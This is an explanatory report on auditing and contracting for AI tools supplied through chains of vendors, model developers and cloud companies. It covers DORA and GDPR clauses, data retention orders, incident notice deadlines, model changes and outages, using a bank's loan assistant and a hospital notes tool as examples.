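An auditor can start with one wrong summary and trace it down the chain. Suppose the summary gives an applicant's net monthly income as €3,400, but her payslip shows €3,400 gross and €2,600 net. The bank has both documents, so its own records prove the error. If the vendor's log shows that its software extracted both figures correctly and sent them to the model with the right labels, the model made the mistake. The auditor then needs to know which version of the model wrote the summary, and whether the previous version would have made the same mistake. If the developer still offers the previous version, the vendor can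 send it the same text several times and compare the answers.

A full audit needs more records, and different companies hold them.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Payslips, summaries and loan officers' corrections | How often summaries are wrong, and for which applicants | The bank |
| The vendor's instructions to the model, its settings and the dates of changes | Whether the vendor's own change caused a fault | The vendor |
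| Request logs that identify the model version | Which version wrote each summary | The vendor, if it keeps them; otherwise perhaps only the developer |
| Test results on payslips before each update | Whether anyone checked that the update worked for this purpose | The vendor |
| Model documentation and the developer's own test results | The model's intended uses and known weaknesses | The developer; the vendor should have the documentation |
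| A log of changes between model versions | Why the model began to behave differently | The developer |
| Records of access to stored payslips | Who opened applicants' files | Each company, for its own systems |
| Records of physical security and backups | Whether the data centre is secure and the data recoverable | The cloud company |

The bank or the vendor holds most of the evidence about accuracy, and the vendor has signed the bank's audit clause. A bank with weak rights over the developer can therefore still do a useful audit. It should begin with its own loan files, which it can check without a supplier's permission, and then inspect the vendor's logs and tests. It will usually learn more about the data centre from an assurance report than from a day's visit.

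The developer's change log is the hardest item to replace. A bank that can't get it can still test the effects of a change, because the European Commission's regulation requires contracts to include a right "to perform tests on ICT" as well as to inspect. The bank could prepare 500 payslips with known answers, including many from people on variable hours, and have the vendor run them through the assistant before each update. If the new model made more mistakes, the results would not explain why, but they would give the bank a good reason to refuse it. Using invented or anonymised payslips would keep real applicants' data out of the tests.

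Privacy terms can remove evidence that an audit needs. If the developer deletes prompts and answers immediately, its auditors will have no payslips to compare with summaries, and the vendor's log may be the only record of what the model received. The hospital has the same problem with its notes tool. NHS England wants suppliers to delete their copies once the note is in the patient's record, but to check whether the tool omitted an allergy, an auditor has to compare the note with the recording or transcript. The hospital could have a clinician check a sample within a day or two, before deletion, and keep only the result. It should agree on this with the vendor at the start.

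### Running a pooled audit

European banks and insurers already audit cloud companies jointly. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which financial firms formed in 2017, lets its members combine their audit rights and send one team drawn from their internal audit departments. The members agree on a scope with the cloud company, and the team then reviews documents, interviews staff and inspects sites. The audit covers subjects that matter to every member, such as access to customer data, encryption and change management. Each member receives the findings but has to decide for itself what they mean for its own services. Planning, inspection and reporting take months, so a joint audit is a poor way to investigate a recent incident.

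Banks that share a supplier can save a lot of time by auditing it jointly. Suppose twelve banks each need 100 days of auditors' time to inspect the same supplier. Separately, they would spend 1,200 days, and the supplier would host twelve teams. If a joint inspection takes 240 days because its scope is wider, each bank contributes 20 days and the supplier hosts one team. A small bank also gets access to specialists it could not afford to employ.

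The loan assistant's bank may find it harder to join a pool that audits the model developer, because it has no contract with the developer. The regulation describes pooled audits as organised with "other contracting financial entities or firms" that use the same supplier's services. The vendor has a contract with the developer, and although it is not a bank, the word "firms" seems broad enough to include it. The vendor could join the pool and share the results with its banks, if the developer's confidentiality terms allow that. Better still, the developer could agree to let all vendors' regulated customers join.

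A pool of the vendor's own customers is easier to arrange. Ten banks that use the loan assistant could appoint one firm to examine the vendor's logs, instructions and test results. They would learn more about the summaries from this than from another inspection of the developer's security. Each bank would still have to check its own loan files, because its applicants may differ from those of the other banks. The banks should also agree beforehand on who may see the findings, especially if a bank's supervisor asks for them.

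### What suppliers object to

Model developers and cloud companies can reasonably object to inspections for two reasons besides the risk to other customers' data on shared machines. Visitors to a data centre are a security risk, and a developer with thousands of business customers could not admit an audit team from each one, let alone from every bank that buys from those customers.

EU rules provide ways to address each objection. The bank can appoint specialist auditors, who can sign confidentiality agreements and follow the site's security rules. Alternative assurance can protect other clients' data. Pooled audits reduce the number of visits, and a developer can negotiate how often audits happen, because article 8(3)(h) refers to carrying them out "in line with the agreed frequency". But a supplier can't use these arrangements to rule out inspections altogether, since the European Commission's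 regulation still requires "effective access to data and premises".

The number of requests is the most serious of the three problems for a model developer. A large cloud company has many banks as direct customers and can arrange audits with them, but hundreds of banks may use a developer's models through vendors without the developer knowing who they are. The developer could reasonably refuse to negotiate with each bank, but it could hold one pooled audit a year, open to any regulated institution that uses its models through a vendor. That would cost much less than hundreds of separate visits and would give the banks a right they could use in practice.

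Concerns about security and other customers' data don't justify withholding a change log or the results of tests on financial documents. Developers may have commercial reasons to keep these secret, but a neutral auditor could examine them under a confidentiality agreement. If a developer refuses a request, the bank should ask which of these concerns is the reason, because each has a different remedy.

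### How much checking firms actually do

The best recent evidence comes from the UK, where DORA does not apply. On 26 October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, published their fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire.

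Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024, and 39% of all reported systems. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements.

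These figures are useful, but firms rated their own knowledge and decided for themselves which systems were highly material. The ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total, so percentages of systems largely reflect a few large firms, while the figures on knowledge count each respondent once. The regulators warned against direct comparison with earlier surveys because the respondents and the scope had changed. Their 2024 survey covered 118 firms, and Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that nearly half of those using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. The two results don't measure a trend, though they seem to reflect the same problem.

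A firm that relies on vendor assurance may also run its own tests, so the 81% does not show how many firms rely on it alone. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because many firms apparently have AI policies without the checks that would show whether those policies work. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms completing the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar proportions reported leakage testing or periodic system reviews.

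Wraight reports that 34% of respondents named suppliers' limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI. But the most common governance difficulty, selected by 54%, was applying their own model risk principles to vendors' models. Those principles often assume that the bank can examine how a model works. A bank can adapt them by testing the vendor's product on known documents, even if the developer keeps the model secret.

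A week before the survey, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. The FCA drew them from its supervision, its discussions with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test AI systems. The examples cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*.

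The guidance is meant to help firms apply existing rules, and the FCA has long said it will not introduce AI-specific rules. Latham & Watkins still expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the FCA's examples and be ready to produce evidence. Lawyers quoted in Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* predict enforcement over failings the FCA has detected at more than 200 firms. Law firms have a commercial interest in predicting enforcement, but keeping the evidence takes little effort. For the loan assistant, a UK bank could keep the sample of payslips it checked, the errors it found, its questions to the vendor and the vendor's answers, including any refusal by the developer.

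## Passing down security duties and incident notices

An auditor can check a supplier only against its promises. Most suppliers make similar security promises because many of their customers ask for encryption, controlled access and an outside certificate. Their promises about what happens to a customer's text and about reporting incidents vary much more.

### Security controls that every company already has

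The bank can pass down duties to encrypt data, check logins, remove former employees' access and test for weaknesses through the loan assistant's supply chain with little argument, because developers' standard terms usually cover them already. The bank should ask suppliers to meet a recognised security standard or its equivalent rather than the bank's own password rules.

The bank can check most of these controls through assurance reports, but each report covers one company, and a weakness may lie in the connection between two. For example, anyone who steals the vendor's access key for the developer's service can pose as the vendor. The bank should ask who can read the key and how quickly the vendor can replace it. It could also watch the vendor replace the key when few people are using the loan assistant. If the replacement stops the assistant from working for an hour, the vendor will be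 reluctant to do it in an emergency.

### Limits on what suppliers do with the text

A developer with a perfect security report may still keep payslips for 30 days and let its staff read some of them. Both practices depend on the model, features and account settings the vendor chose, so the bank has to check the vendor's configuration.

| Duty | Why a supplier may refuse or qualify it | What the bank should check |
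|---|---|---|
| Short or no retention | Stored text helps it investigate misuse, and some features need it | The host's written approval for the vendor's account, the setting itself and every feature the assistant uses |
| No human review | Staff may read text that looks like misuse | The terms for the exact model, what triggers a review, and who the reviewers are |
| Processing in named countries | The host may use another region when one is busy | Region settings and request logs, plus where staff with access work |
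| No training on the text | Developers usually accept this for business customers | The contract, the account's data-sharing setting and the vendor's own plans |

Retention is the most complicated of these. OpenAI says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it removes text sent through its programming interface (API) from its logs after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep the text. How long OpenAI stores text for the application's own use depends on which functions the vendor calls and how the vendor configures them. Under "Zero Data Retention", a separate arrangement for business customers, OpenAI doesn't log the text at all. A vendor can test part of this by trying to retrieve yesterday's answers. Retrieving them shows that the host stored them, but the host may still have a copy that customers can't see even if the attempt fails.

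The bank can't observe human review from outside, so it has to rely on the contract and audits. Zero retention also helps, because nobody can later read text that the host never stored.

OpenAI says it does not train on business data "by default", but the vendor, as OpenAI's customer, can opt in, so the bank's contract should forbid that. The contract should also forbid the vendor to train its own software on the payslips, which OpenAI's promise doesn't cover. Questioning the model is a poor way to check whether payslips were used, because a model may have been trained on a payslip without being able to repeat it.

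### When a court suspends a promise to delete

OpenAI's exception for legal requirements became important in 2025 because of a copyright case. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023. In January 2025, the Times and other publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI deleting its logs, because they wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence that it reproduced their articles. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused to order wholesale preservation, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. She gave the hypothetical example of a user who had used ChatGPT to get round the newspaper's paywall, then deleted the chats after hearing about the lawsuit.

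When the publishers asked again in May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would set those chats aside without an order. Wang's *Order* of 13 May 2025 directed it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required deletion. Her second *Order* (2025), three days later, acknowledged "contractual obligations" that OpenAI might have to its users but did not lift the first. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the first order on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

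OpenAI said the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a Zero Data Retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. If the loan assistant's vendor had an API account without such an agreement, OpenAI had to keep applicants' payslips, even though neither the bank nor its applicants had any connection with the lawsuit. If the bank's own staff used ChatGPT Enterprise, the bank might wrongly have concluded that the order didn't concern it.

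OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from requests "originating from within" the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to listed website domains, wherever the requests came from. On 22 October, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the remaining data and that it had not given the data to the publishers or the court.

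The exemption for European requests may not have covered every European applicant. In an application built on the API, the vendor's server sends the request, so if an EU bank's vendor ran its servers in Virginia, its requests arguably originated in the United States. The court's order doesn't address this situation, so the vendor would have had to ask OpenAI how it had classified the logs.

The court later ordered OpenAI to produce to the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The sample excluded API and business customers, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports, so it contained no payslips from a vendor's API account.

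In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, The New York Times (2026) and other publishers allege that OpenAI disobeyed the preservation order. They say OpenAI had to replace over a million conversations in the sample because it kept deleting logs, and that it destroyed "virtually all" of its API logs. The motion doesn't make clear when the API logs disappeared. These are one side's allegations, and *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November. A bank two contracts away from OpenAI could not have checked for itself whether its applicants' payslips still existed.

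A deletion clause can't override a court order, so the surest protection is for the host not to store the text. Zero Data Retention protected customers this way during the OpenAI case, though it also removes records that an auditor might need. The exemption for ChatGPT Enterprise was less secure because it depended on the court, which confirmed it two weeks after the order, according to OpenAI.

If the host stores text, the bank should look closely at the exception to deletion for legal requirements. Article 28 of the GDPR lets a processor keep personal data after the service ends only if EU or member state law requires it. "Legally required" in a developer's terms can include an order from any country's courts. The bank should ask for the GDPR's narrower wording. If the developer won't accept it, the contracts should at least require immediate notice of any order that stops deletion, where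 the law permits notice. They should also require the supplier to store the retained data separately, restrict access to it and confirm in writing once it has been deleted. The bank shouldn't tell applicants that their payslips will always be deleted after 30 days.

### What starts each reporting deadline

An institution may have to report the theft of payslips or transcripts within hours, but it can't report an incident it doesn't know about. The main laws differ on whether a supplier's knowledge counts as the institution's.

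| Law | Institution's deadline | What starts the clock | Does the supplier's knowledge count? | Supplier's deadline to tell its customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | First notice to the supervisor within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | The bank becomes aware of the incident, then classifies it | The rules refer only to the bank's own awareness | No fixed number of hours |
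| GDPR | 72 hours to notify the data protection authority | The controller becomes aware of the breach | Not until the supplier tells the controller, in the EDPB's view | "Without undue delay" |
| US banking agencies' rule | 36 hours to notify the regulator | The bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred | No | As soon as possible, for a serious disruption of four hours or more |
| HIPAA | 60 days to notify patients, and HHS too if the breach affects 500 or more people | The hospital knows of the breach, or should have known | Yes, if the supplier is the hospital's agent | 60 days |

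The DORA deadlines come from Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301. If the bank classifies an incident as major only after the first 24 hours, it has four hours from that decision to send the first notice. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of that notice. The bank may pay its vendor to file these reports, but remains responsible for them.

Under the GDPR, a controller must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. In a 2017 draft, European regulators treated a controller as aware as soon as its processor was. Under their final guidelines, which the EDPB has since updated, the 72 hours start when the processor informs the controller. This is fairer to a hospital that knew nothing, but a slow supplier also delays the notice to the authority.

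The US banking agencies' rule, which banks have had to comply with since May 2022, directly requires companies that provide certain services to banks to notify those banks of disruptions. The vendor might therefore owe no notice if someone copied payslips while the loan assistant kept running normally. The rule also probably wouldn't make the developer notify the bank, since the developer's customer is the vendor.

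HIPAA's deadlines for reporting a breach can run one after another. If AWS discovered a breach of the notes tool's transcripts, it would have up to 60 days to tell the vendor, the vendor another 60 to tell the hospital, and the hospital 60 more to tell patients, for a total of 180. If the vendor is the hospital's agent, the hospital's 60 days begin when the vendor discovers the breach, and the total falls to 120. These are outer limits, and each company must act "without unreasonable delay", so one that had all the facts in the first week could violate HIPAA long before day 60.

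An institution that learns of an incident late may still meet all these deadlines, but its supervisor can ask why it signed a contract that allowed the delay.

### How three 72-hour clauses become nine days

Suppose each of the loan assistant's three suppliers has 72 hours under its contract to notify the next company up. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the cloud company discovers that an outsider has copied stored payslips. It tells the developer at 9 a.m. on Thursday, the developer tells the vendor on Sunday, and the vendor tells the bank on Wednesday of the following week. The bank learns of the incident nine days after its discovery, even though every supplier met its deadline.

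The bank then has until Thursday morning to send its first DORA notice, if the incident is major, and until Saturday morning to notify the data protection authority. The authority could therefore first hear of the theft twelve days after the cloud company discovered it. The delay could be longer if the clauses count the 72 hours only from when a supplier has "confirmed" a breach, because each company could investigate first.

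Vendors probably took the 72-hour figure from the GDPR, where it is the controller's deadline for notifying the authority. It is a poor model for a supplier's notice, because a processor must notify the controller "without undue delay". A processor that knew exactly what had happened but waited three days because its contract allowed it would probably have breached that duty.

| Notice terms | When the bank learns |
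|---|---|
| 72 hours at each of the three steps | 9 days |
| 72 hours for the cloud company and the developer; the vendor forwards notices within 4 hours | 6 days and 4 hours |
| 72 hours for each, but the developer notifies the bank and the vendor together | 6 days |
| 24 hours at each step | 3 days |
| 72 hours for the cloud company, which notifies the bank directly | 3 days |
| 24 hours for the cloud company and the developer; the developer notifies the bank directly | 2 days |

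The bank's contract binds only the vendor. If the companies below the vendor use all the time they are allowed, news of an incident will take at least six days to reach the bank, even if the vendor forwards every notice instantly. A bank can demand notice within 24 hours of *any* subcontractor becoming aware, which gives the vendor a reason to negotiate shorter deadlines further down the chain, but the bank will still learn late if the vendor fails to get them.

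Direct notice saves the most time, but the cloud company probably doesn't know that the bank exists. The developer may recognise the vendor's account without knowing which of the vendor's customers sent a particular payslip. A simple solution is for the vendor to give the developer a dedicated email address for security notices and automatically forward everything sent there to each bank's incident team. The vendor needs the developer's permission to share confidential notices like this. The banks will also receive some false alarms, but these are worth accepting for several days' warning.

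A bank could use wording like this in its contract with the vendor:

> (1) The Supplier must notify the Customer's incident contact within 24 hours of learning of, or reasonably suspecting, an incident that may affect Customer Data, the Service or the accounts used to run it. (2) The Supplier must forward a subcontractor's notice of such an incident within 4 hours of receiving it, even if the Supplier has not finished its own investigation. (3) The Supplier must arrange for each subcontractor that handles Customer Data to notify the Customer directly. If a subcontractor refuses, the Supplier must tell the Customer before using that subcontractor for the Service. (4) Each notice must state what the sender knows so far. The Supplier must provide the affected records, or a list of the people affected, within 48 hours of being able to obtain them.

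An early notice under paragraph 1 can start a bank's own deadlines before it knows much about the incident, so some banks may hesitate over that paragraph. But the GDPR expressly allows a controller to supply information in stages, and DORA requires far less in the first notice than in later reports.

### Who told whom about the Mixpanel breach

Paragraphs 1 and 4 would have been useful in November 2025, when an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyse visits to the website where API customers manage their accounts. The two companies' public statements give most of the timeline.

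| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 November 2025 | Mixpanel detects a "smishing" campaign, meaning phishing by text message |
| 9 November | By OpenAI's account, Mixpanel becomes aware that an attacker has exported a dataset |
| Not published | Mixpanel tells OpenAI that it is investigating |
| 25 November | Mixpanel gives OpenAI the affected dataset |
| 26 November | OpenAI publishes a statement and is notifying affected users and organisations |
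| 27 November | Mixpanel discloses the incident publicly |
| 19 December | OpenAI corrects its description of who was affected |

Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* gives the first date, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* gives the date the incident was publicly disclosed. The rest comes from OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The stolen data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, but it did not include prompts, answers, passwords or access keys. OpenAI first described those affected as API users. It later said that some ChatGPT users were also affected and that it had notified them at the same time as the others.

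OpenAI announced the breach a day after it received the dataset, but 17 days after Mixpanel learned of the theft. Neither company's statement gives the date of the first warning, so it is unclear whether Mixpanel notified OpenAI late. OpenAI probably couldn't identify everyone affected until it had the records. A clause that required only prompt notice would have let Mixpanel send a one-line warning on 9 November and the dataset more than two weeks later. Paragraph 4 therefore sets a separate deadline for the records.

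Mixpanel says it contacted all its affected customers, which in this case meant OpenAI. OpenAI then wrote to affected users and the administrators of affected organisations. If the loan assistant's vendor had been among them, its staff would have received the emails. The bank would have learned of the breach from the news unless the vendor chose to tell it.

The vendor might well have had no duty to do so, because the stolen data didn't include any payslips and a clause on breaches of customer data would not have applied. But a list of the people who manage the vendor's OpenAI account is very useful to a criminal who wants to trick one of them into revealing the key, and OpenAI itself warned of phishing. Paragraph 1 therefore covers the accounts used to run the service. The bank needs to hear when a leak at any analytics company in the chain puts the vendor's administrators at risk, but it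 doesn't need a full set of security terms with each of those companies and would never get them.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said it would raise security requirements for all its suppliers. Some customers sued. In a case against both companies, Mixpanel argued that the plaintiffs could not win because they were OpenAI's customers, not Mixpanel's, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy. The plaintiffs dropped the case before the judge ruled on that argument. Rankiteo's *OpenAI and Mixpanel*, a brief secondhand summary, reports that Mixpanel won the dismissal of another suit, by a company called Zebraline, but that the judge let Zebraline refile its negligence claim. A bank that sued the loan assistant's developer or cloud company after a leak should expect the defendant to argue that the bank was not its customer.

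## Managing changes, outages and exit

A vendor usually plans a change of supplier in advance, so the bank can ask for notice and a chance to refuse. Articles 5 and 6 of the European Commission's Regulation 2025/532 set out what an EU bank's contract should provide when the service supports critical or important functions.

### Notice, objection and termination

Under article 5, the vendor must tell the bank about any material change it plans to make to its subcontracting "well in time" for the bank to assess the new risks and judge whether the vendor can still keep its promises. The contract must set a reasonable period for the bank to approve or object. The vendor may go ahead only after the bank approves or the period ends without an objection. If the change exceeds the bank's risk tolerance, the bank has to object and request modifications before the period ends.

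Silence therefore counts as consent, so a new company can join the chain if the announcement goes to a former employee's inbox and nobody reads it. The article doesn't define "material" or set a number of days, so the contract should do both. For the loan assistant, the bank could define a material change as a new model developer, a new country or a new company handling payslips, and ask for 60 days' notice.

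Article 6 lets the bank reserve a right to terminate if the vendor makes a change despite the bank's objection, makes it early without approval, or subcontracts something the contract doesn't explicitly allow. These three cases don't cover a vendor that respects the objection but can no longer run the service, perhaps because its old model host is closing. Recital 11 supports a broader right to terminate whenever the bank assesses that a change exceeds its risk tolerance. The bank should add that right to the contract.

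The bank may also miss changes further down the chain. Article 5 covers the vendor's changes to "its subcontracting arrangements". But if the developer moves the loan assistant's model to another cloud company, the vendor's own contracts stay the same, even though payslips now go to different machines. Under Recital 10, banks are expected to hear of relevant changes within the chain, so the contract should expressly mention such moves.

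### How Claude arrived in Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft's addition of Anthropic's models to Copilot, its AI assistant for Office and other business software, shows how a change of subcontractor reaches customers. *Microsoft 365 Copilot to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (McCann, 2025) reports that in September 2025 customers had to opt in and accept Anthropic's own commercial terms. Microsoft then made Anthropic its subprocessor, which brought Anthropic's Claude models under Microsoft's terms. Customers in the EU, the European Free Trade Association and the UK got different default settings from most others.

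| Date | What changed | Default for EU, EFTA and UK customers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude became available in parts of Copilot | Off |
| 8 December 2025 | A new Anthropic setting appeared for administrators | Off, but on for most customers elsewhere |
| 7 January 2026 | Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor | Off, and customers who had opted in had to do so again |
| 4 May 2026 | A separate setting allowed Claude in Excel and PowerPoint | On |
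| 9 December 2026 | The main Anthropic setting is due to change | On, unless an administrator has turned it off |

The May change added a setting that applied to customers who had not enabled the main one, according to a Microsoft notice that the IT company itelio reposted as *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*. The new setting sent processing outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process business customers' data within the EU and EFTA, although the data was still stored inside it. According to another Microsoft notice, Claude stayed off by default in the same countries for editing documents in Word, so an administrator who had checked one setting could easily be wrong about another.

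Lamanna's *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) promised on 5 November that Claude's processing for EU and EFTA customers would move inside the boundary by the end of 2026. The post still described Claude as off by default. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would switch it on in December for every customer that had made no choice. UK customers face the same switch-on date, but Anthropic processes their data in the US, according to Constantin's *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (2026). An EU bank should confirm that its own processing has moved before it relies on the promise, because Claude may be switched on before the move is complete.

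If the bank's drafting tool were Copilot, articles 5 and 6 wouldn't apply, because the tool doesn't support a critical or important function. The bank would still be entitled to notice of a new processing location under DORA and of a new sub-processor under the GDPR. If loan officers used Copilot on applicants' bank statements, the bank would probably need the full article 5 procedure.

Microsoft's method resembles that procedure. Customers had 30 days between when the setting appeared in December 2025 and the change in January, and silence counts as consent under both Microsoft's method and article 5. The setting is more useful than an ordinary objection in one way, because a customer can refuse Anthropic and keep Copilot, though it may lose some features. But 30 days over Christmas is a short time for a bank to assess a new subcontractor, and the person who sees the notice is probably an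 IT administrator who has never read the outsourcing contract.

If a bank left the setting alone in January because it was content with "off", Microsoft's system does not treat that as a refusal. The bank should select "off" explicitly, record why, and send Microsoft's administrator notices to whoever manages the contract.

The new subcontractor also had subcontractors of its own. Berry (2026), in *Data Risks*, noted in January that Copilot's Claude requests went to data centres that were mostly Amazon's and Google's. A bank that had chosen Microsoft as its only cloud provider could therefore also depend on Microsoft's two main competitors.

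### When only the model changes

With Copilot, a new model can also change which contract terms apply without adding a new company. Anthropic must keep customers' data when they use advanced models such as Claude Fable 5. According to Microsoft documentation quoted by Topedia Blog, Microsoft's customer agreement and data protection terms don't cover that data. These models have a separate setting, which is off by default. A bank that turned it on would lose the protection of those terms for the data Anthropic keeps, even though its application, vendor and model developer had not changed.

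More often, a new model version changes the output. The loan assistant's summaries may get longer, or the model may start treating a one-off bonus as regular income. The companies in the chain are the same, so a clause on subcontractors doesn't require the vendor to give notice. The vendor may not have chosen to upgrade, because some hosts offer model names that automatically point to the latest version. The bank should require the vendor to use the full name of a fixed version.

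Fixing the model version doesn't prevent every change. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults in the systems that ran its models. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose, affecting 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour. Customers got worse answers from a model whose name and version had not changed. Only regular tests on documents with known answers would have shown the bank using the loan assistant that something was wrong.

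The Solicitors Journal recommends three terms for planned changes: a minimum notice period, access to a separate test environment, and a right to postpone a change that carries an unacceptable risk. For the loan assistant, they could read:

> The Supplier must give the Customer at least 90 days' notice before it changes the Model, its version, or the terms on which any company may store or read Customer Data. For at least 30 of those days, the Customer may test the change on its own documents in a separate environment. If the tests show an unacceptable risk, the Customer may postpone the change for as long as the existing version remains available. If a subcontractor gives the Supplier less than 90 days' notice, the Supplier must forward that notice within two working days.

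The bank should allow an exception for urgent security fixes. It also needs a lighter rule for the vendor's own instructions to the model, which the vendor may adjust every week. The vendor could run the bank's 500 test payslips before each adjustment and send the bank the results.

### Sixty days to replace a model

The right to postpone ends when the developer or host retires the old version. In late 2025, Anthropic promised in its published policy to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Microsoft promised the same for generally available models on its Azure cloud. AWS allowed at least six months between marking a Bedrock model as "legacy" and withdrawing it. OpenAI gave three months' notice in April 2025 that it would withdraw GPT-4.5, which it had sold as a preview. These companies can change their policies, so the vendor should check the current notice periods and ask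 for a longer one in its own contract.

Sixty days is a short time when several companies have to act in turn. Suppose the vendor takes three days to tell the bank, then three weeks to adapt its instructions to the new model and test them. The bank spends two weeks running its payslips and examining the errors. The vendor fixes what it can, and the bank tests for another two weeks. The bank's risk committee needs two weeks to approve the result, and a gradual introduction takes two more. The total is 80 days, so the old model would be withdrawn on day 60, while the bank was still waiting for the committee's approval.

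A hospital has a similar list, but with an update to its clinical safety case instead of a risk committee review. It will also want clinicians to compare notes from both versions, which they have to fit around seeing patients. AWS's six months' notice would be enough for either institution, so a vendor has reason to consider buying the same model through a cloud company. If the host gives only 60 days' notice, the vendor should start testing each new model when it comes out, well before the old one's retirement is announced.

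### Three layers at 99.9%

An outage gives no notice at all. Suppose the loan assistant's vendor, developer and cloud company are each available 99.9% of the time, which allows each about 9 hours of failure a year. The assistant works only when all three do. If their failures are independent, the bank multiplies the figures:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.997

A vendor that promises a hospital 99.9% availability for an AI assistant while relying on two suppliers with the same target has promised more than it can expect to deliver. If each of the three companies is available 99.9% of the time and their outages don't overlap, the assistant is available 99.7% of the time and fails for about 26 hours a year. To achieve 99.9% overall, each company would need about 99.97%, or less than three hours of failure a year.

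Failures often aren't independent, because many companies use the same cloud services. In a chain like this, that overlap reduces total downtime. If all three companies always failed at the same time, the bank would lose 9 hours of service a year.

A bank that relies on a backup model host is exposed if the backup fails at the same time as the main host. Two hosts that fail independently, each available 99.9% of the time, would both be down for about 32 seconds a year. If both ran in the same data centres and failed only when those failed, they would both be down for about 9 hours a year, and the backup the bank paid for would never work when needed.

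### What recent outages interrupted

On 20 October 2025, a fault at AWS disrupted services for about 15 hours, longer than a 99.9% uptime target allows in a year. According to AWS, two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service in Northern Virginia. Engineers restored the address within three hours, but other AWS services that depended on the database took much longer to recover. In the UK, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble using their accounts, which they had little reason to think depended on machines in Virginia. The trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood and the AI search company Perplexity also had problems.

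Nine days later, a faulty configuration change in the Microsoft service that directs internet traffic caused an outage of more than eight hours. It affected Microsoft 365 and, for a time, NatWest's website, although the bank's mobile app kept working. Google Cloud had failed in a similar way that June. Because Cloudflare's storage service relied partly on Google, it failed too and took down products whose owners may never have bought anything from Google.

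In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Many family doctors in England lost their records system, and the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham cancelled non-urgent procedures. No hospital had approved that update, so a contract that covers planned changes to the model should also require suppliers to explain how they test and phase in their own software updates.

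Financial authorities expect AI to increase this kind of dependence. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) finds that advances in AI are deepening connections across the financial system through "common technologies and providers". The European Central Bank advises firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud companies and to plan fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. This advice is also relevant in the UK, where outside suppliers provide over half of the AI systems that firms in the regulators' survey rated as highly material.

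### Why a service credit is not a fallback

The usual remedy for an outage is a service credit, a discount on a later invoice. The bank using the loan assistant pays €600,000 a year, or €50,000 a month. If its contract gives a 10% credit for a month with a 15-hour outage, the bank gets €5,000 off. If 600 applications are waiting and each takes 20 minutes to read by hand, loan officers have 200 hours of extra work. Credits give the vendor a modest incentive to avoid outages, but the bank should make sure it has other remedies too.

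DORA's subcontracting rules require more, but they may not cover every outage. Article 4(1)(g) requires the vendor to ensure continuity throughout the chain if a subcontractor fails "to meet its contractual obligations". A developer that sells its model "as available" promises no particular level of service, so an outage may not breach its contract. On a literal reading, the vendor would then have no duty to ensure continuity. The bank can close this gap by requiring continuity whenever a subcontractor's service is unavailable, whatever the reason.

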